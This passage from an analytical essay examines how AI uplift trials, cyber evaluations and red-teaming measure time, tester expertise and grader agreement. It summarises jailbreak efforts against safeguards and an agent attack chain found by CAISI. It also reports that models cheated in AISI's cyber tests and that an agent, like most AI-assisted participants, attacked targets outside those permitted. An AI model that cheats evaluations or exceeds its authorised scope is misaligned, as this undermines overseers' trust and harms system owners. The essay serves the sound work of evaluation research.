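*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) did follow individuals, and found that they changed little. People who later became heavy users already interacted with models differently in their early conversations. Bing Copilot's users changed as a group, but mainly because newcomers differed from earlier adopters. This weakens the case that Anthropic's result reflects learning, though the study focuses more on how people used models than on how well they did. Most of those people also had no particular reason to improve. Someone who spends months on one difficult project has a much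 stronger incentive to work out what the model can do.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's trial with software developers, comes closer to measuring skill. It compared how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools, and found no meaningful difference in the tools' effect between developers with more and less prior AI experience. METR also grouped the tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor, an AI code editor, but considered the results unclear. After publication, one developer told METR that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. The trial had so few developers that one such mistake could change the apparent learning curve.

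METR also warns that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. If a developer takes ten hours on a task without AI and five with it, AI saves five hours. If a year of relying on AI raises the unaided time to twelve hours, the saving grows to seven, although the developer is no faster with AI than before.

A change in behavior recorded in office or programming logs doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become more skilled. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), developers who used AI typed an average of 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for those who did not. More typing might mean more finished work, longer programs or more time at the keyboard.

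In the laboratory trial, participants' earlier experience with language models did not clearly change how much model access helped them with cell culture (p = 0.12), but the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train people in using models more intensively and more often.

Training participants would bring a study closer to measuring what a practiced user could do. Most practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants should have training or experience with AI when a study aims to measure a model's maximum capability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training can introduce biases, for instance by changing what participants pay attention to. The results may also go out of date as the public gets used to AI. Paskov and colleagues list users' changing skill among the reasons a result from one group of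 participants might not apply to people later.

### Is the bias systematic?

If short sessions systematically understated uplift, trials that followed people for longer would usually find that the gap between the groups widened. Zhang and colleagues collected answers every half hour and found that the gap widened on most of the written tests, but not on their longest task.

None of the biology trials described earlier varied the time limit while keeping access to the model the same. Amazon's trial, with its six-hour and ten-hour groups, came closest.

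Short sessions understate what a person with a model could eventually achieve, provided that the person keeps working and the task is possible for them. The evidence does not support the claim that short sessions systematically understate uplift. Whether they understate or overstate it probably depends on how many people have already finished. In the worked example, the gap between people with and without a model grows until half of those without one have finished, and then shrinks.

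On that basis, a longer laboratory trial might have found more uplift on the core tasks, which only about 6% of participants completed, but not if the models gave no real help with the hard steps. On cell culture, where 55% of people without models succeeded, more weeks might well have narrowed the gap in success rates and increased the measured time saved.

Running one long trial and recording progress throughout would be the cheapest way to find out, since it would also provide results for every shorter period. But people pace themselves according to the time they have, so someone with 250 hours might spend the first ten reading, when they might have gone straight for an answer if they had only ten. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different time limits, with and without a model, and tell them the limit before they start.

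## How is human time used in cybersecurity tests of AI?

Reports on AI and hacking use hours in several easily confused ways. An "eight-hour test" could be a trial that gave participants at most eight hours, a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, or a working day that an expert spent looking for flaws with a model's help. A model might finish the second kind of test in minutes, and the expert in the third might have needed another week.

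### Meta's one-hour sessions

In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model made people better at hacking (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a practice attack without the model, then an hour with the model on a different attack of similar difficulty.

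Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model than without it, and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

These differences are hard to interpret because everyone used the model in the second session. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. On the other hand, some may have felt rushed because the second session ran into their meetings, and some may have sat waiting for the model's answers. One answer that Wan and colleagues reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, and fifty like it would take up half of a one-hour session.

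### Two trials with eight-hour limits

Controlled trials of AI assistance with hacking are still rare. The two most informative appeared in 2026, and both gave participants eight hours.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. In it, 157 people, from novices to technically skilled users, attempted three simulated attacks. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant.

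Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They also exclude everyone who ran out of time, so the time limit may make the time saved look smaller than it was.

AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If motivation was a large part of this, the models helped partly by getting people to try for longer. Safeguards used up some of that time. Half of the participants with AI got refusals, and 40% of those, or a fifth of the whole AI group, needed at least three follow-up messages.

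The results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The human operators did little except deal with stuck processes. A trial that gave people 16 hours with 2025 chatbots would probably not have predicted this.

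Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They matched 40 participants into pairs by experience, then randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code, an AI agent, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone attacked an identical copy of the same network, and experts scored each security flaw that a participant demonstrated. The researchers also ran the agent once without a human partner.

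| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | Single run |
| Average number of flaws demonstrated | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found flaws inside the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score, 158, came from someone working without it. The agent alone found more flaws than the average participant but never got into the internal network. Some participants got further by pressing on after the model reported that it had run out of options. One told it to keep looking, and it then reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

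The time limit cannot explain why Yu and colleagues found a large benefit and the RAND researchers did not. The better tools probably explain much of the difference, though the participants and targets also differed. The scoring may have contributed too, because Yu and colleagues gave points for partial progress on an attack when the eight hours ended, while RAND's main measure was whether people completed the entire attack.

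Real intruders often have much longer than test participants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers in 2025 had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them. Those are calendar days, and an intruder might work for only a few hours in that time. But they can wait for an opportunity and recover from mistakes, which participants in an eight-hour trial mostly cannot do.

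### Hacking competitions

Competitions run longer and attract more people, but they are poor substitutes for trials. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest, with no comparison group working without one. The best autonomous agent scored enough points on the same challenges to have come second. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting often held the human teams back more than the model's reasoning did, which means extra time with a model helps less when the user can't explain the problem to it.

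The NeuroGrid contest included teams with and without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But teams had signed up for one side or the other, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled or committed to begin with. The contest was open for 72 hours, but some teams may have spent only an evening on it.

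### How long would a person need?

AISI measures the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long a human expert would take to do them, then estimates the longest tasks that a model can reliably complete on its own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given a fixed computing budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

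AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it asked experts to estimate the time needed, and it warns that these estimates could be too high or too low. It has the least evidence for the hardest tasks. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI has timed only a few people on these six.

If the estimates were twice the true time for every task, the doubling time would stay the same, because correcting them would halve every task length. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious because they change the doubling time. Suppose models progress from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 14.1 months, which is three doublings at 4.7 months each. If the "eight-hour" tasks really take an expert four hours, there were only two doublings, and each took about seven months. That error alone would account for most of the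 difference between AISI's two estimates.

Timing a few people gives only a rough estimate of how long a task takes, because people vary so much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) lists how long people took to solve several hacking challenges. On one, beginners averaged three hours and experts 37 minutes. On another, people of intermediate skill averaged 7.67 hours, with a standard deviation of 9.07 hours. The average time of four people from a group that varied this much would have a standard error of about 4.5 hours. Professional experts may vary less, but an estimate based on a few of them could still be far off.

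Some researchers use cheaper substitutes for timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a given challenge. The prompt supplies reference points, such as 5 to 10 hours for expert challenges with complex attack chains, so the model's estimates partly reflect the researchers' assumptions.

Competition records can differ even more from the time people spend working on a task. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median time to solve a challenge fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026, but these times are measured from the start of the event. A team that slept, solved ten other challenges and then spent 40 minutes on this one could have a recorded time of 26 hours. Using only the fastest team's time would instead underestimate how long a typical expert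 needs, since the best of several hundred teams is much quicker.

Human time describes how difficult a task is for humans, but the same task can be much easier or harder for a model. Some models also cheat, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer to a 12-hour task by cheating has not shown that it can do 12 hours' worth of work.

### A 20-hour attack on a simulated company

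AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

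The average of 22 steps is 69% of the total, but it could account for much less than 69% of the 20 hours if the later steps are harder. The network also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. A person attacking a real company might spend many more hours trying not to be noticed.

The 20-hour estimate suggests that the timed trials could miss substantial uplift. To finish an attack of this length in eight hours, a participant would have to work two and a half times as fast as AISI assumes. With a model that doubled their speed, they would still need ten hours, so a trial that counted only completed attacks would show no uplift.

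### Sixty hours on HAWK

Companies also learn about a model's abilities by having experts work with it on open-ended problems, without a comparison group. OpenAI relied partly on such work when it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The paper doesn't state how long the experts spent.

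Anthropic published more detail about its work on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures are a way of proving that data is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had withstood two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

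Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, spread over a week, and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly contributed project management. The 60 hours are not person-hours. Several copies of the model worked together, and Anthropic does not report how much time the researcher spent on the project.

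HAWK was open to review for two years, but the reviewers may have spent thousands of hours on it or very few, so the two years can't be compared directly with the 60 hours. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended well-known tools and did not need fundamentally new mathematics. Human experts might well have found it if enough of them had spent long enough looking in the right place.

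### What would a one-day assessment have reported?

Outside testers often work under tight deadlines. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says that access to a model before its release is often brief.

An eight-hour day would have covered 13% of the 60-hour HAWK project, and a full 24 hours would have covered 40%. If 60 hours were the average time to success and the success rate per hour were constant, the chance of finishing would be about 12% in eight hours and 33% in 24. These chances are probably too high for a typical target, because Anthropic was describing its strongest results, and similar projects may take much longer or fail.

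After one day, the testers would most likely have reported that the model had found no serious weakness. Two copies of the model investigated the idea behind the attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. If the assessment had ended between those two events, its records would have marked the right idea as a dead end, and the testers could even have given that as a reason for the result. If the idea had come early enough, they might instead have reported a promising lead they had not had time to check.

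Anthropic's second result is clearer evidence that short assessments can miss what a model can do. The model was attacking a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At the end of the first runs, it reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and a one-day assessment could easily have reached the same conclusion. The researcher told the model to keep looking for something new. The model found the main idea at least three days after starting on the final target, then took a few more days to refine it. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best previous one on the weakened cipher, but it does not threaten full AES.

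Checking the AES result took much longer than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, so a one-day assessment could have reported only an unconfirmed claim, even if the model had found the attack that morning. The HAWK result was easier to confirm because the researchers could run the attack in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge.

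## Does it matter who the testers are?

The researcher who attacked HAWK with Claude was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project. That suggests a person can get a lot from a model without specialist knowledge. But tests also need people to attack safeguards and people to grade the results, and a doctorate can be essential for one of these jobs and nearly irrelevant to another.

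### The plant disease exercise

The 16-hour crop disease exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026 also compared specialists with generalists. The company wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons program would otherwise have to recruit. The teams worked on a beneficial problem instead of a weapon. They had to devise a new way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease.

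Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast or the fungus that causes it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the teams' plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

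Six teams is a very small sample. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. In a standard statistical model of rankings, this would happen about one time in eight if a specialist team had a 60% chance of beating a generalist team, and one time in 22 if it had a 75% chance. The result is moderate evidence against a large advantage for specialists, but hardly any against a small one.

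Nobody did the task without the model, so it isn't clear that specialists would have done better than generalists without it. Two days of planning on paper might suit people who read widely as well as it suits people who know one fungus in depth, with or without AI. To find out, Anthropic would need to test specialists and generalists both with and without the model. It would also need many more people, because splitting six teams among those four groups would leave some groups with only one team.

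The exercise also can't separate the biologists' contribution from that of their partners, because every team had a language model expert. One unusually good partner could have put a generalist team in first place. The generalists were PhD microbiologists, so the result is about whether one kind of trained biologist can replace another, not whether a novice could replace either.

The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average, but Anthropic does not specify who would be doing the work. Each pair spent two working days, or four person-days. The teams were therefore about 36 times as fast with the model if the average means days for a pair, or about 18 times as fast if it means days for one person. Across the full range of estimates, the speed-up could be anywhere from 10 to nearly 48 times. It also depends on whether the graders imagined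 a rice blast specialist or someone who would first have to learn the field.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, with five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored marginally higher than the three generalist teams. The best generalist team still beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner in the exercise, concluded that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise but that specialists kept a modest edge by spotting technical details. For example, specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

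With so few teams, the reversal between June and September probably means little. Both results are consistent with narrow specialization helping a PhD biologist modestly, or not at all, on a two-day planning task with these models.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from testing the next model, Mythos 5.2, on different problems. A team with expertise in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, wrote the highest-rated report, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 72.5 for the rice blast plans. Since Mowshowitz considers Mythos 5.2 moderately more capable than its predecessor, the shorter estimate presumably reflects the different tasks and graders. These estimates are therefore a poor way to compare models unless the same graders assess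 the same task.

### What does a user need to know?

Anthropic's June card also contains evidence that expertise matters a great deal. In its chemistry tests, Mythos 5 performed at the user's own level. People got more from the model when they had more scientific expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. The company also thinks the best results often take repeated attempts.

This fits with the rice blast result if a user mainly needs enough knowledge to ask good questions and notice bad answers. A PhD microbiologist probably knows enough to do that for a plant disease, and the partner supplied the skill in using AI models. Testers of Mythos 5 needed such knowledge to catch its errors. It gave figures with equal confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them from nearby values or invented them. The only way to tell was to derive the figures again, which someone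 without the training can't do.

Anthropic's STEM fellows met a similar limit when they joined the red-teaming of Mythos 5.1. They tried to design a harmful agent, following instructions like those the experts had received. The model contributed substantially to the design, but the plans were rated only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

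Scientific training does not guarantee that someone will benefit from using a model, though. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of releasing a hypothetical organism, shortly before a report on the danger became public. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than people who used web search. The test was small and the model is now old, but the participants had the kind of degree that reports usually describe as expertise.

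Skill with models may also matter more than reports usually acknowledge. In its 2024 trial, RAND randomly gave some teams a language model and had experts score each team's plan for a biological attack. After the ordinary teams struggled to get useful help from the models, RAND added a team of people skilled at jailbreaking, and that team got the highest score of all 15. However, this was only one team, and it started later than the others. Fewer experts graded its plan, which also skipped a review stage that tended to lower scores. Its members may also have been good at research.

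When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on planning a catastrophic biological attack, it used five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced language model user. Splitting the expertise this way is a reasonable imitation of a well-resourced group, whose members would not all need the same skills. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. But because the test measured only whole teams, it can't show how much worse a team would have done without its biologist or its language model user.

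When people claim that experts get more from a model, they may mean that experts perform better with it than novices do, or that it improves experts' performance more. Suppose a specialist's plan would score 60 without the model and 70 with it, while a novice's would score 10 and 40. The specialist with the model is more dangerous than the novice, but the novice gets three times the uplift. Anthropic's observation about chemists seems to concern how well people did with the model. Trials with a comparison group can measure the improvement. In the hacking trial that RAND ran for AISI, the estimated gain on the easiest attack was larger for novices than for technical participants, though most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

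A model can also supply some of the expertise that a novice lacks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models gave significantly more helpful advice than PhD-level experts when experiments went wrong. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with models outscored experts on most of the tests that allowed comparison, although the experts had less time and no models. These findings suggest that a doctorate matters less for answering questions when a model is available, but they are weaker evidence about tasks in which the user has to notice that the model is wrong.

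### Who is good at attacking safeguards?

Testing biological safeguards takes people who can get past them and people who can judge whether the resulting answers are accurate and dangerous, so AISI used a mixed team. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes specialists in AI red-teaming and biosecurity looking together for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's systems. The team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and found some of the jailbreaks with automated methods. OpenAI particularly credits the team's ability to turn knowledge of a system's design into attacks, which is an engineering skill.

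CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, is a clearer example of why mixed teams help. The CAISI team had expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. It found two new software flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them. A team with only conventional security skills might have reported the flaws as harmless. The CAISI team went on to combine them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

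AISI also recruits from several fields. In a 2026 job notice, it describes its chemical and biological team as including virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning researchers, behavioral scientists and policy specialists. In another notice, for a research post, it asks for hands-on research experience with language models and publications in leading machine learning venues, and counts red-teaming experience as an additional strength. These notices are evidence of what AISI looks for when hiring, but not of which staff find the most jailbreaks.

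Years of experience can't be much of a guide to a tester's ability, because AI red-teaming is so new. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had been doing it for only one or two years. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, was 25 when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the team's work. In the test the article describes, the team sent thousands of automated prompts before a chatbot answered a question about a biological weapon. Automated testing of this kind depends more on programming ability than on years in a profession.

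The interviews also suggest that people's backgrounds affect how they understand the task. Practitioners trained in language processing tended to think of red-teaming in terms of the classification problems they already knew. Ten testers with the same training might therefore overlook the same weaknesses, and replacing a few of them with people from other fields could help more than adding ten more with the same background.

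Researchers could test directly whether doctorates or past jailbreaks better predict success by comparing testers' qualifications with what they later found. Anthropic could try this with its first classifier bounty, since it had the applicants' written answers and the logs of what they did afterward. The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic had already selected people partly for their experience, and because nobody found a universal jailbreak. The researchers would have to use partial successes, such as the number of questions a participant got answered.

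Past success should be a better predictor than a doctorate if testers differ greatly in skill. In the hypothetical group from earlier, ten of 100 testers have a 10% chance of success per hour and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance. After ten hours, an average of 6.5 of the skilled testers and 0.9 of the others would have succeeded. A tester who had succeeded would then have about an 88% chance of being skilled, compared with 10% for a tester picked at random. A doctorate would be equally informative only if skilled testers were about 65 times as likely as the others to have one.

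Real differences in skill may be much smaller than this, and some successes show very little skill. Someone who got past weak safeguards using a published method has mainly shown that they can follow instructions. A success against a similar, well-defended system is better evidence of skill. For example, Trajectory Labs adapted its earlier approach to the final version of Fable 5's safeguards.

### How much do expert graders agree?

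Graders need subject expertise because a wrong protocol can look convincing to anyone else. But experts also disagree. When Anthropic asked experts to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The median of these scores is 3 and the average is 2, so how capable the model looks depends on which one is reported.

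Each of these experts rated a scenario they had developed themselves with the model. The third chemist may have had stricter standards than the other two, chosen a harder problem or used the model less skilfully. If every expert had also rated the others' scenarios, Anthropic could have told whether the low score came from the grader or the session.

People may also overrate their own work. Expert red-teamers judged the catastrophic scenarios they produced with Mythos 5 to be largely feasible. Reviewers who stress-tested the plans from the five three-person teams found critical gaps in every plan. These were different plans, so self-grading may not explain the difference, but the contrast is a good reason to have someone else check.

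*Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace world-leading specialists. But it objects that this conclusion depends heavily on subjective ratings from what may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. With three graders, one person changing a score from 0 to 3 raises the average by a full point.

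Some disagreement between graders is reasonable. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* points out that biology problems often have many valid methods, so a grader who prefers one may mark down a plan that uses another. Detailed scoring rules can reduce this problem, but they may reward the wrong things. On one automated virology task, Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than an earlier model, partly because its shorter answers left out small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable.

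Experts from different fields can also disagree because they are judging different obstacles. In Amazon's trial, operational experts rated the six-hour plans three times as likely to succeed as technical experts did. Averaging the two groups' estimates would hide their disagreement about where such a plan would fail.

Publishing how often graders agreed would help, but a raw percentage can mislead when most plans fail. Two graders who each pass 10% of plans at random will agree on 82% of them, because they will both fail 81% and both pass 1%. Real graders with the same pass rate who agreed on 85% would be doing barely better than chance. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than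 chance.

Agreement among graders also affects how to interpret the rice blast exercises. The September graders could not tell specialists' plans from generalists', which could mean that the plans were equally good. But if the graders disagreed widely about which plans were good, their scores may have been too noisy to reveal a difference.

### What does "PhD experts" leave open?

The phrase does not specify the field, and even Anthropic's use of "expert" is hard to follow. Its June card describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet, then appears to call the same trial "the non-expert PhD exercise". It also refers to "non-expert teams" in the biological trial, although each team included a PhD biologist. Anthropic presumably means that these people did not specialize in the weapons-related problem they were given. That distinction is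 sensible, but another company could accurately describe the same people as PhD experts.

A recruiter's name is even less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists the participants in Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons planning trial as contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, and names Deloitte as the grader. A reader can't tell whether the participants had worked in a laboratory or had used a language model for research.

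For testers who use a model, how closely their training matches the task and how much practice they have with models matter most. A doctorate in the right field is good evidence of relevant training but almost no evidence of practice with models. If the task involves laboratory work, recent bench experience matters too, since a computational biologist may never have maintained a cell culture.

For someone attacking safeguards, the best credential is probably a record of breaking similar systems, followed by research or engineering experience with language models. Subject experts still need to check the answers. For a grader, a doctorate in the specific subject is relevant, especially alongside practical experience of the procedure in the plan. Even then, readers need to know how many people graded each plan, whether they knew who wrote it, and how often they agreed.

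The distinction matters most when testers fail. If ten PhD virologists can't get past a model's biological safeguards, their failure is some evidence about what other virologists could do, but weak evidence about what a skilled jailbreaker who has never studied biology could do.

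## Can credentials or logged hours stand in for diligence?

Ten well-qualified testers who find nothing may have searched hard, or they may have stopped early because the report would look the same either way. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly with repairmen, job applicants, doctors and mechanics in mind. Hours and credentials can both be evidence of how hard a person worked, but they become weaker evidence once the client starts paying for them.

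### Hidden effort

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed contracts in which a client can't see how hard a worker tries, and the results depend partly on effort and partly on luck. With a flat fee, the worker has no financial reason to try. If the client pays only for results, the worker bears the risk of bad luck and will want compensation for it. The best available contract is a compromise, and is worse than the one the client and worker could sign if effort were visible.

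In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed 0.25 for an effort of 1. If the owner can't see it, the payment has to rise with the machine's running time, starting from about 0.06 if the machine fails at once. The repairman then puts in an effort of only 0.5, and the machine lasts half as long on average.

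The owner can do better with more information, such as whether the part that failed was one the repairman looked after. Holmstrom worked out exactly when such a signal is useful. Let x be the result, y the extra signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because then anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. In every other case, a contract that uses the signal can make both people better off, however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

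Logged hours easily meet this condition if they are recorded honestly. But the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth, which could be very little. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) explain in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that the benefit of a more precise signal is hard to compare with its cost, because economists typically can't solve for the best contract. Real contracts also leave out useful signals. For example, chief executives' bonuses often aren't adjusted for how other firms in the same industry did (VoxEU, *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*).

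Two cheaper forms of monitoring in the 1979 paper seem well suited to red-teaming. A client can investigate only when the result is bad, or check at random. For a developer worried about lazy testing, the suspicious result is a report of no findings, so it makes sense to read the logs behind those reports first. Random checks work especially well when they are precise. If a check reveals effort exactly and the penalty can be large enough, even a very small chance of being checked is enough to deter testers from slacking.

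All of this assumes that the worker can't fake the signal. *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011) studies what happens when they can. If perfect fakes cost nothing, the market fails completely. Otherwise, under the best contract, the employer punishes suspicious signals and is lenient about bad ones, so that workers have less reason to hide them. By that reasoning, a developer should be more worried by a log of exactly eight hours every day than by one with an unproductive week.

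### Skill multiplied by hours

Suppose a system has one flaw, and a tester finds it with probability

1 − e^(−skill × hours),

where skill is the tester's success rate per hour, assumed constant. A specialist has a skill of 0.02 and a generalist 0.005, so the specialist is four times as good.

| Tester | Hours | Skill × hours | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
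| Generalist | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Specialist | 25 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Specialist | 100 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Generalist | 10 | 0.05 | 5% |

The generalist who works for 100 hours is more than twice as likely to find the flaw as the specialist who works for ten, so a reader who knew only the testers' credentials would favor the weaker test. With only the hours, a reader would treat the two 100-hour tests as equal, although the specialist has an 86% chance of success and the generalist 39%.

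The difference also matters for null results. If a reader initially puts the chance that the flaw exists at 50%, that estimate falls to 45% if the specialist finds nothing in ten hours, to 38% if the generalist finds nothing in 100 hours, and to 12% if the specialist finds nothing in 100 hours.

Suppose the developer pays a flat $10,000 for a report by a specialist who could earn $200 an hour elsewhere. Ten hours of work cost the specialist $2,000 in lost earnings, for a net gain of $8,000. A hundred hours cost $20,000, for a net loss of $10,000. If the report will probably conclude that there is no flaw either way, the specialist has a strong reason to stop after ten hours. The developer then gets an 18% chance of finding the flaw, though it may have thought it was paying for an 86% chance.

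Paying for hours creates a different problem because testers can pad their logs. At $100 per logged hour, a generalist who logs 100 hours earns $10,000 even if only 30 of those hours were real. The chance of finding the flaw would then be 14%, but anyone who believes the log will put it at 39%. A tester can also pad the log without being dishonest, by spending an hour sending slight variations of a message that has already failed.

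Counting hours also leads the developer to hire the wrong people, because a higher total looks better in a model card. With $10,000, the developer could buy 100 honest hours from the generalist or 50 from the specialist at $200 each. The specialist's 50 hours have a 63% chance of success.

The developer could avoid both problems by paying only for flaws, as bug bounties do, but a good system may not have any. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, the specialist who works for 100 hours has about a 9% chance of winning a prize. The prize would have to be about $230,000 to cover the lost earnings, or more for somebody who dislikes risk. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers was $25,000. Bounties therefore motivate people least when the system is strongest, which is also when developers most want to cite a null result.

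Combining hourly pay with prizes is probably better than using either alone, but it doesn't remove the problem of unmeasured work. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. A red-teamer also has several tasks, including thinking up new approaches, trying them and writing down what failed. If the developer measures only time spent sending messages, testers are likely to send more messages and spend less time thinking.

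Credentials do help in interpreting a failure, because a miss is stronger evidence of low effort when the tester was expected to find the flaw. Suppose a tester misses a flaw that later comes to light. A specialist would miss it 14% of the time after 100 hours of work and 82% of the time after ten, so the miss is about six times as likely from a specialist who worked only ten hours. For a generalist, the same two figures are 61% and 95%, so the miss is only weak evidence of low effort.

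### What does a credential signal?

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a signal, meaning something job applicants do to impress employers, separates good applicants from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to send.

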